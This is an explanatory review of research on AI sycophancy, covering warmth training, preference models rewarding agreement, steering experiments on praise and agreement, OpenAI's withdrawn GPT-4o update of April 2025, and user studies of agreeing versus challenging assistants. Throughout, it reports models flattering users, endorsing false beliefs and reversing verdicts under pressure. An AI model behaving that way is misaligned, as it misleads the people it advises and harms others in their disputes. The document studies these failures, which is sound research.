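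In self-validation, confidence multiplies the effect of the thoughts a person already has. Petty and colleagues found this mainly in people who had thought a lot. In an invented example, the same compliment raises two men's confidence in their own thoughts from 0.5 to 0.8. One has thought of three points in his defence and one against, so his attitude goes from 1.0 to 1.6. The other has spent days thinking about the quarrel and has eight points in his defence and three against, so his attitude goes from 2.5 to 4.0, which is two and a half times the increase. This larger increase depends on his extra thoughts being mostly favourable. If he had eight points in his defence and six against, he would gain no more than the first man.

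People with a high need for cognition may also be better at defending their own views. In *The impact of need for cognition on interpersonal influence*, an experiment on group discussion, high scorers tried harder than low scorers to convince their companions and produced more persuasive arguments. They were not better at the task the group had to solve, and they became less effective at it as groups got larger. They can presumably produce good arguments for themselves too, though the experiment did not test this. If so, when an assistant tells them they are right, they may think of further reasons that are better than the assistant's.

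In a chat, a user's effort also shapes what the assistant has to work with. A user who likes to think may write a longer, better organised account that explains his motives and answers likely objections. An assistant inclined to agree can then restate his best arguments in polished form, and he may mistake them for additional support.

On the other hand, high scorers should notice weak reasons, and a poor defence may leave them less sure. They may also think of the sister-in-law unprompted. But Enke's experiment suggests that extra thought may do little to make up for what the assistant left out.

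### Telling amplification from resistance

Researchers could run an experiment to find out which of these tendencies is stronger. A few days beforehand, they would measure participants' need for cognition, their opinion of a real quarrel and how certain they are of that opinion. Some participants would then describe the quarrel to a neutral listener. The rest would get a reply that agrees with them and gives strong reasons, weak reasons, or only a verdict and praise.

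Suppose each agreeing reply raises low scorers' certainty by about 0.5 points on a 7-point scale, compared with the neutral listener. The invented figures below show what could happen to high scorers.

| Agreeing reply | If they resist agreement (invented) | If they weigh the reasons (invented) | If they build on agreement (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weak reasons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
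| Verdict and praise only | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In a study that used only well-argued replies, people who score high in need for cognition would be more affected than low scorers in two of the three cases, and the results would not show why. Those two cases differ when the replies give weak reasons or none. High scorers who are weighing the reasons are then barely affected, while those who are building on the agreement become surer with almost no help from the assistant.

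As a second check, researchers could ask participants to list their thoughts. People who build on the assistant's agreement should add arguments of their own, while people who resist it should write down doubts about the assistant or points in the sister-in-law's favour. Researchers could then give everyone her side of the story. Participants who had built a defence would have a rebuttal ready, but those who had simply adopted the assistant's verdict would have little to say in reply.

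People who score high in need for cognition may have already thought their disputes through and start near the top of the certainty scale. Their certainty then has little room to rise, which a researcher might mistake for resistance to persuasion. A small average change could also hide opposite changes within this group, if some people notice that the assistant's reasons are weak and become less certain while others improve on those reasons and become more certain.

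Such an experiment would have to be large. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the effect on felt rightness was roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Suppose it was 0.75 for people one standard deviation above average in need for cognition and 0.45 for people one below. Researchers would need about 1,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with 800 in the live chat. With a six-statement scale as unreliable as the one in *Many Labs 3*, they would need about 2,100.

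## Whether tone and agreement can be changed separately in training

Most of the experiments so far changed an assistant's replies by rewriting them or by giving the model new instructions. But developers shape the assistants people use largely through training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model. If training a model to sound warmer also makes it agree more, developers can't simply change its style and leave its content the same.

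### One score for the whole reply

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its replies. People compare two replies or rate one thumbs up or down, and developers often train a second system, called a preference model, to score replies by predicting those judgments. They then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each reply gets a single score, so any opening compliment, the verdict and the reasons all become more likely together.

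In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that the preference judgments used in training tend to favour replies that match the user's views. Summarising later research in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) write that people and preference models both rate replies higher when they affirm the user, so training rewards agreement even when the user has the facts wrong.

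A model can become warmer this way even if nobody rewards warmth. Suppose, using invented figures, that agreeing replies get a thumbs-up 60% of the time and disagreeing ones 40%, whatever their tone. If 80% of warm replies agree with the user but only 40% of neutral ones do, then warm replies get a thumbs-up 56% of the time and neutral ones 48%. Training would push the model towards warmth, at least at first. Likewise, raters who cared only about warmth would end up rewarding agreement.

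*CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, describes a loop in which preference training rewards warmth in place of substance, and evaluations that give a single score reward it again. It calls the result social sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) shows how a test can separate warmth from agreement, using 50 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair share a warm opening sentence and a few sentences of reasoning, but one draws the conclusion that the facts support and the other sides with the user. A scoring system that flags both replies is detecting warmth, while one that flags only the second is detecting agreement. An earlier scoring system for validation had flagged several warm replies as sycophantic, including one that told a recruiter a careless promise had caused "real harm".

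### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when developers train for warmth alone. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten conversations.

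The warm style included empathy, informal wording, words like "we" and validating language. The training therefore changed validation as well as tone.

Each model answered 1,625 questions with checkable answers, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

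To measure agreement, the researchers added a wrong belief to each question, as in "Is the Earth flat? I think the Earth is flat." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the original models', compared with 6.8 points higher when the user stated no belief or emotion. Most of the 11-point increase therefore reflects a general loss of accuracy, and about four points reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user.

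The gap between warm and original models also varied with the emotion users expressed. It grew to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The sadness result is a concern for personal advice, because people often ask about a quarrel while they are still upset.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

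- **General damage:** the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Weaker safeguards:** they refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- **Shorter replies:** their replies were shorter on average, but after adjustment for length the increase in errors was still 7.0 points.
- **Training of any kind:** three of the models also learned from the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates changed by anything from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

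Instructions to be warm, given without any training, also reduced accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

The models trained on cold rewrites are the strongest evidence that warmth caused the errors. But those rewrites were direct and concise as well as unemotional, so they may have improved the models in ways that hid some damage from the training. The study included no model trained on the original replies.

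### A challenge to the warmth explanation

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and used three models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewritings.

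The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three sets of questions that both studies used. The averages cover five models in the first column and three in the others.

| Questions | Warm replies, Ibrahim and colleagues | Warm replies, Shi and colleagues | Original replies, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −8.4 | −5.7 | −7.0 |
| Trivia | −4.9 | −6.7 | −7.0 |
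| Medicine | −8.6 | −5.3 | −5.0 |

Shi and colleagues found that models trained on the original replies lost about as much accuracy as models trained on the warm ones. They conclude that the loss comes mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. A model trained on long chats of uneven quality may get worse at short factual questions, however friendly the chats are.

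This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, using about ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, and their training did broader damage. For example, the DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies. The warm models in the earlier study kept their mathematical ability, so a general mismatch explains their errors less well. That study also ran its cold comparison only on the three larger models, so no model has been tested with both controls. Small models may be easier to damage.

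The challenge also provides little evidence about agreement. In Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, models chose between two answers, one of which suited the user's stated views. Before extra training, the three models resisted the user in only 4% to 6% of cases, so they had almost no room to become more agreeable.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set in which the tone depended on the task. Replies about mathematics were direct, those about mental health were warm, and those to users seeking agreement were firm. With this training, the Llama model resisted the user in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%, but still sided with the user about nine times in ten. A comparison model trained on uniformly warm replies to the same questions stayed at 3.7%. The difference may not be due to tone alone, because a firm reply to someone who wants agreement probably also reaches a different verdict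 from a warm one.

The two studies also found different effects of emotion. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, all six models they tested agreed with the user slightly less often. The difference may come from the tests, because Shi and colleagues mainly used a forced choice between opinions, while the other study used factual errors. Sadness seems to make some warm models more agreeable on factual questions, but this isn't a general rule.

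### Looking for praise and agreement inside a model

A different kind of research looks at what happens inside a model when it agrees or gives praise. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. If praise has a consistent effect on those numbers, researchers can find it by comparing averages:

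Praise direction = average hidden state with praise − average hidden state without praise

In an invented model whose hidden states have only two numbers, replies with praise might average (3, 1) and replies without it (1, 1), which gives a praise direction of (2, 0). If agreement changed only the second number, its direction might be (0, 3), and adding the praise direction to a hidden state would not change agreement. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

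Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this method on simple arithmetic and factual claims. They counted a model's agreement as sycophantic if the user said that 18 − 12 is 5, and as genuine if the user said 6. They included only questions that the model answered correctly when no answer was suggested, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They created examples of praise by adding remarks such as "You are fantastic" to both correct and incorrect replies.

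In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The model seems to represent agreement in general first, and only later whether the claim it is agreeing with is true. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement at every layer.

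Finding different directions doesn't prove that a model uses them independently, so the researchers also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model is writing and checking how the reply changes. The table shows the change in how often the target behaviour appeared, in percentage points averaged across layers. The largest change in either of the other two behaviours is in brackets.

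| Model | Steering towards sycophantic agreement | Steering towards praise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Steering mostly changed the behaviour it targeted, though steering praise in the Llama model had a noticeable side effect. Steering was also selective after the researchers removed the other two behaviours' directions from the hidden states. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, it was less precise but still selective.

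The models almost never agreed sycophantically with the simple claims to begin with, so the main tests show that researchers can add agreement without adding praise. A developer who wants less sycophancy has to remove agreement from a model that already has a lot of it, which is a different task. The researchers also used exaggerated praise that they inserted themselves, and they did not study warmth or sympathy for a user's feelings.

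Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as one thing. If the examples mix flattery with false agreement, the average difference between them and ordinary replies lies partly along the direction for each, so steering along it changes both. A developer who saw both fall could wrongly conclude that reducing flattery had reduced false agreement.

### Facts, opinions and good reasons to agree

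Agreement may itself be more than one behavior. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared what happens when a user pushes back after a model has corrected a false claim and after it has stayed neutral on an opinion. They found one direction in the models' internal representations for giving in on facts and another for giving in on opinions.

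In Gemma-3-12B the two directions were similar (0.84), and steering with either one changed both behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B they were almost unrelated (−0.11), and each worked much better on its own kind of case. Using the two directions separately in the Llama model cut the rate of giving in on opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. In some models, reducing agreement with false facts may therefore do little to stop the model from telling users what they want to hear about their own behaviour.

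Reducing agreement with users can also make a model less likely to accept claims from trustworthy sources. Shapira and colleagues added claims to multiple-choice questions and attributed them either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. For half of the questions, the model had first answered incorrectly and the added claim gave the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions to resist the user had a similar side effect within a single model.

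This need not contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that steering sycophantic agreement left genuine agreement nearly unchanged. Their models could already answer correctly, so genuine agreement didn't require them to revise an answer. Shapira and colleagues tested whether models would revise an answer when they had a good reason to. A developer needs to check both behaviors. If the man later mentions that his wife had asked him to tell his siblings, a good assistant should reconsider its verdict, and one that has only learned to resist users might not.

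Shapira and colleagues also questioned whether models agree with users to gain their approval. They told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, but the user's false belief influenced it about as much as when the user would see it. This finding applies to factual questions, and a model may behave differently when someone's feelings are at stake.

Models also agree with users when they have no chance to flatter them. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether each of up to 600 everyday choices was good or bad. They kept the choices on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time, then asked again with a user who preferred the opposite. They told the models not to mention or address the user's preference, which ruled out openings such as "I like your choice". The models still reversed their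 verdicts, at rates from 5% for Gemini-3-Flash to 56% for Mistral-7B. Across all the models, the rate was 32% for relationship questions and 13% for health questions.

Jiang and colleagues count every reversal as sycophancy because the user gave no new argument. That seems too strict for some questions, since whether a choice is good for someone can depend on whether they like it. But the replies would sound neutral to a reader who didn't know the verdict had changed, so removing flattery from an assistant would not remove this kind of agreement.

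### Separate directions, shared training

The findings on warmth training and internal directions need not conflict, because the researchers changed the models in different ways. Vennemeyer and colleagues adjusted a hidden state along a direction they had chosen because it marked exaggerated praise. This increased praise but hardly changed agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to imitate thousands of warm replies, which allowed any internal changes that made such replies more likely. This made the models agree more.

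Those changes could easily involve agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so warmth in human writing often comes with a reluctance to contradict. Training a model that has learned this pattern on warm text may shift it towards both warmth and agreement, even if it has separate internal directions for them. The internal evidence shows that the two can be separated, at least for praise, but the training evidence suggests that this may not happen by itself.

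Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how far warmth training shifts a model along its direction for sycophantic agreement. If the shift is large, they could cancel it and see whether the model stays warm but stops giving in to users. If the model still gives in, something other than that direction is responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues instead suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement to the training data, such as replies from skilled therapists, and rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly.

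In a training example of this kind, the assistant might acknowledge that the man at Christmas was excited and had not meant to hurt anyone, then tell him that he should have waited. With enough such examples, a kind tone would no longer predict a favourable verdict. GPT-4o might not write such examples reliably, because it softened the criticism when it produced the friendly rewritings for Cheng and colleagues.

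### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the model had started to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update had therefore changed both the tone and the substance of the model's advice.

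OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes meant to improve memory and use fresher data. Each change looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This is the company's early assessment of its own failure, and it did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

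Three kinds of testing failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but testers had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

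The user trial measured how much users liked the model, not whether it influenced them. The expert testers noticed a change in the model's manner, but nobody checked whether its verdicts had changed too.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the model's previous version. Restoring it reversed every change to tone and substance together, so we can't tell from the episode which of them caused the harm. GPT-4o also remained sycophantic afterwards. It was one of the two models in Conlon and Schwardmann's 2026 experiment, where even the baseline chatbot favoured participants' leanings.

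OpenAI's longer-term plans were mixed. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, which could catch bad verdicts if the tests cover them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawal, it also promised a choice of default personalities, which is mostly a matter of style. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might penalise advice that people come to regret, but someone who never learns what a reply left out may stay satisfied with it.

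### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version in force when OpenAI withdrew the update already discouraged sycophancy. It allowed a model to empathise with the reasons for a user's view, but not to change its own position just to agree. The written guidance therefore already separated a kind tone from agreement, but OpenAI's training still produced a model that broke the rule.

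In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's knowledge and uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

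A one-sided reply can be honest in a narrow sense, because each of its statements may be true. The value of human agency seems to address one-sidedness better, since people can't choose well if a reply leaves out half of what matters. Faithfulness to human intent is harder to apply, because a man who asks whether he was in the wrong may want an honest opinion or support, and an assistant has to work out which serves him.

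Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also calls for tact without dishonesty. It rules out flattery and white lies, and it treats selective framing as deception when the aim is to create a false impression. But it lets compassion guide what Claude chooses to emphasise. In the pregnancy case, an assistant could omit the sister-in-law's distress to spare the man's feelings and leave him with a false picture of what he did, even though every sentence was kind and true.

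## What users do when the content of replies changes

An assistant can be kind to the man at Christmas and still mention his sister-in-law, but developers have to change the content of its reply, which they can do in several ways. In studies that compared agreeing assistants with neutral or challenging ones, people usually liked the agreeing ones better. The effects on people's judgment varied much more.

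### Five ways to rewrite one reply

Suppose the original reply is: "You're not in the wrong. You told your siblings only after they became suspicious, and you asked them to keep it secret." The table gives five invented rewrites.

| Change | Rewritten reply (invented) |
|---|---|
| Withhold the verdict | "You told your siblings only after they became suspicious, and you asked them to keep it secret." |
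| Add the strongest contrary facts | "You're not in the wrong. You told your siblings only after they became suspicious, and you asked them to keep it secret. But at six weeks you could easily have waited, and you were a guest in your sister-in-law's home." |
| Include the other person's perspective | "You're not in the wrong. You told your siblings only after they became suspicious, and you asked them to keep it secret. Your sister-in-law had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, and she may have felt she had to go on hosting while everyone else celebrated." |
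| Ask questions before judging | "How was your sister-in-law coping before Christmas? What would have happened if you had put your siblings off for a few days?" |
| Disagree openly | "You were in the wrong. You did ask your siblings to keep it secret, but you could have waited, and you were a guest in the home of someone who had just had a miscarriage." |

Withholding the verdict removes the line that a user might accept without reading further. But the two remaining reasons favour the man, so he can easily infer the verdict. People also often take a reply without objections as approval.

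Leaving the answer out of a reply may still help people stay undecided when they should. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions and let them decline to answer any of them. They designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Hardly anyone declined when the advice was available, even if it appeared without a request. Participants with the advice answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, but were nearly twice as confident. A verdict on a quarrel may discourage indecision in the same way, although quarrels often have no correct answer.

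Adding contrary facts deals with one-sided evidence, which users can't correct by reading more carefully. The facts need to be strong, because the man could dismiss a weak objection and still feel that he had considered both sides. In the rewritten reply, the verdict also fits awkwardly with the facts below it, and someone who reads only the first line won't see them.

The sister-in-law's perspective may matter even if it doesn't change who was at fault. People apologise for hurting someone by accident, so the man could become more willing to make amends while still feeling just as much in the right. But the assistant knows her only through his account, so it has to guess at her feelings and should say that it is guessing.

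Asking questions gives the assistant information it lacks. If the man answers that his brother had urged him to tell everyone, agreement may be the right response. Questions can also lead a user to notice considerations he has left out, much as Enke's hint drew attention to the missing numbers. But a user who has already made up his mind may answer in his own favour, and the assistant's verdict could then be as one-sided as before.

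A reply that openly disagrees with the user differs from an agreeing one in both its verdict and its reasons. Disagreement can be as wrong as automatic agreement, because an assistant that opposes everyone also chooses facts to suit a conclusion.

### The assistants that researchers compared

None of the main experiments tested these five changes one at a time. The closest to a clean comparison comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, who ran five studies with 3,075 people in total. They built three versions of GPT-4o:

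- **Sycophantic:** agreed with users' views and supported them.
- **Neutral:** presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.
- **Challenging:** questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

All three assistants had the same instructions about tone and formatting. Because GPT-4o tends to agree even without being told to, the researchers ran each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation. The neutral assistant therefore differed from the sycophantic one in verdict, balance and validation, but probably not much in tone.

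Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The baseline had no extra instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. On one set of questions, where 50% would be neutral, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. The next table shows their results on other tests, in percentages.

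| Behaviour | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50 | 78 | 94 | 94 |
| Accepted the user's framing of the situation | 20 | 50 | 59 | 72 |
| Cleared both sides of the same quarrel | 19 | 25 | 41 | 63 |
| Ended with the right answer after repeated pressure | 82 | 60 | 45 | 9 |

For the third row, Naveed and Fain described each quarrel twice, once from each side, and counted how often the assistant told both people they were not at fault. Both may sometimes deserve that verdict, but an assistant that gives it routinely would reassure both the man and his sister-in-law. The two sycophantic versions validated users equally often, but the stronger one cleared both sides much more often, so measuring only validation would have shown no difference between them.

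The objective version's lead in the last row partly reflects how the test worked. The simulated user pressed for an incorrect or alternative answer, so an assistant that never changed its answer would do well. The test doesn't show whether the objective version would accept a good correction, which models trained to resist users can fail to do.

Hall and Hart's *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, provides a third comparison. According to Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each discussed their own relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. Lee gives the direction of the results but not their size.

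### Opinions, certainty and effort

Naveed and Fain had 200 people talk with an AI assistant about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants changed their ratings of a proposal in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever assistant they used. With only about 50 people per assistant, the experiment could have missed a difference of about ten percentage points.

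Counting changes also doesn't show their direction. On a five-point scale, the objective assistant moved ratings about 0.36 points further towards disagreement with the proposals than the baseline did (interval 0.16 to 0.56). Naveed and Fain point out that people didn't necessarily move away from their own starting positions. On average, they would have if most participants began in favour of the three proposals, which seems likely. Opinions became stronger in 19% of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 26% to 28% for the others.

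Participants became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the baseline, or roughly 20 discussions compared with five. After correction for testing several outcomes, the overall difference between the four assistants fell just short of statistical significance. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale and did not differ reliably between assistants. Every participant chatted with an assistant, so some of that rise may have come from putting an opinion into words.

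The longest study by Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal problems with a single assistant in 12 sessions over three weeks, while others were in a control group without AI. The discussions involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their perspectives than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. Limiting users' certainty may therefore require an assistant that challenges them, at least on subjects like these.

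The researchers ran a separate experiment on conflicts with 1,099 people. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had used the neutral one. The opposing replies may therefore account for much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found between agreeing and opposing replies. Alternatively, participants may have treated the neutral replies as approval. Either way, an assistant that just stops agreeing might do little to change how users see the other person in a conflict.

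Over the three weeks, participants reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic assistant's advice than on advice from the other two assistants. The sycophantic advice was also more focused on the user and showed less consideration for other people. Agreement can therefore make users more likely to act on a bad suggestion without making them surer of their opinions.

People seem to put in more effort when a chatbot challenges them. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer messages, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. Hall and Hart treat this as a sign of greater cognitive engagement, which is close to elaboration. People who talked to the default chatbot showed about as little of this engagement as those who talked to the validating one.

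But users may write longer messages to defend their original view. Edwards and Smith found that people who read an unwelcome argument search for objections to it, so the man could write three paragraphs about why his sister-in-law had no right to be upset. To tell reconsideration from self-defence, researchers would have to count how many points in users' messages support their original view and how many oppose it.

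Extra effort doesn't always improve the result either. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write two short emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revise them after feedback from one of the four assistants. People who used the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, while those who used the mildly sycophantic one added seven. An AI grader found no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails. These tasks were fairly easy, though, so better feedback had little room to help.

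### Effects on people outside the chat

A neutral assistant may have benefits that a measure of certainty does not capture. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 people what kind of support they would want when discussing a personal problem. They wanted understanding, care and recognition of their strengths much more from people close to them than from AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both.

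Another 391 people then talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant about a problem. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel valued (by 0.73). It was no better at giving useful information. Its advantage was in the kind of support people had said they wanted from friends and family.

In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of these assistants, then imagined talking it over with a particular friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic conversation, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough. The man at Christmas might feel less need to talk to his brother, who could tell him how his sister-in-law was doing.

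The three-week study found small effects in the same direction. Participants who used the sycophantic assistant became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between these preferences was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among participants who used the neutral assistant. Users of the sycophantic assistant were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), but did not spend less time with other people. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. The statistical analysis linked lower satisfaction to how closely the assistant matched the people in participants' lives at making them feel understood, though this kind of analysis can't prove causation.

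Unlike the political experiments, the three-week study found no sign that agreement made people rate themselves further above average.

### Lower ratings and users who leave

The most practical objection to honest assistants is that people like them less. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 on average for respecting their viewpoint, and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. After adjustment, the objective assistant's ratings were 0.64 points lower than the baseline's for satisfaction and 0.52 points lower for trust. Hall and Hart's participants also enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again.

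Part of this drawback may come from style. Naveed and Fain instructed the objective assistant to push back directly, keep replies short and skip unnecessary praise, while they instructed the sycophantic versions to be warm. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant expressed it. Developers could try stating contrary facts more warmly before concluding that users dislike hearing them.

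People still preferred agreement when Ibrahim and colleagues kept their instructions about tone constant, so tone can't fully explain the preference. In their fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled assistants and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. Participants who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

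More agreement doesn't always make an assistant more appealing. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic assistants got significantly higher ratings than the baseline, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more one-sided chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. A developer may therefore lose nothing by removing the most extreme agreement, but replacing an ordinary assistant with a challenging one is risky.

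Some users also want their chatbot to challenge them more. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, several participants called their chatbot a "yes-man", and one wished it would "fight with me a little bit more". One participant came to this view only after months of use, and an experiment with a single conversation would miss a change like this. Interviews can't show how common the wish is, and people who generally want to be challenged may still dislike it on a bad day.

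Lee also sees a case for validation, because not every conversation is about learning something and a chatbot that opens with objections could be cruel to someone who needs comfort. An assistant can acknowledge the man's feelings first, or ask whether he wants support or an opinion. But it shouldn't tell him he did nothing wrong if the facts don't support that.

Users who give an assistant low ratings may also switch to a more agreeable one. Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment supports this concern, since more than half of the participants chose the sycophantic assistant after trying all three. But the published statistics imply that about 25% and 20% chose the other two, so a large minority preferred an assistant that did not take their side. In the three-week study, about 16% of the participants with an assistant failed to finish all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between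 the three assistants. This is only weak evidence that users would stay with a less agreeable assistant, because the researchers paid people to stay and ordinary users can switch at any time.

Developers could let users choose how much disagreement they want, as Lee recommends, with less agreement as the default for advice and important decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that choice alone would be enough, because most people in their experiment chose agreement. The two positions are compatible if the default matters more than the option to change it, but none of these experiments tested a default that users could change.

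Making replies less agreeable may be fairly easy technically. Lee describes simulations by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and a simulated user with delusions. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut delusion-endorsing replies by 73.8%. No real users took part, so the simulations don't show how people would respond to the changed replies.

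### When the user is right

Adding contrary facts can mislead a user who was already right. Journalists use the term "false balance" for giving two sides equal space when the evidence mostly supports one. An assistant that always gave an equal number of points for and against would be following a fixed rule, so its replies would depend on the truth as little as those of an assistant that gave only favourable points.

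In the film example, suppose the user starts out 60% sure that films are getting longer, and that ten equally strong and independent facts bear on the question. Each fact in favour doubles his odds, and each fact against halves them. The table shows what he would believe if he took the facts in each reply at face value.

| Facts in the reply | If eight of the ten facts support him | If two of the ten facts support him |
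|---|---|---|
| All ten | 99% | 2% |
| Two for him, none against | 86% | 86% |
| Two for him, two against | 60% | 60% |
| Five, in the same proportion as the ten | 92% | 16% |

The second and third replies leave him with the same belief whether he is right or wrong. If he is right, the balanced reply leaves him further from the truth than the flattering one. Only the first and last replies move him in the direction the evidence supports. A developer should therefore aim for a fair sample of the evidence, which will often favor one side.

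That is easier with film lengths than with quarrels. Nobody can list every relevant fact about the Christmas visit, and fair-minded people may disagree about whether being a guest matters more than having asked for secrecy. In such cases, an assistant can give the strongest consideration on each side and explain why it finds one more important, so that the man can question its verdict.

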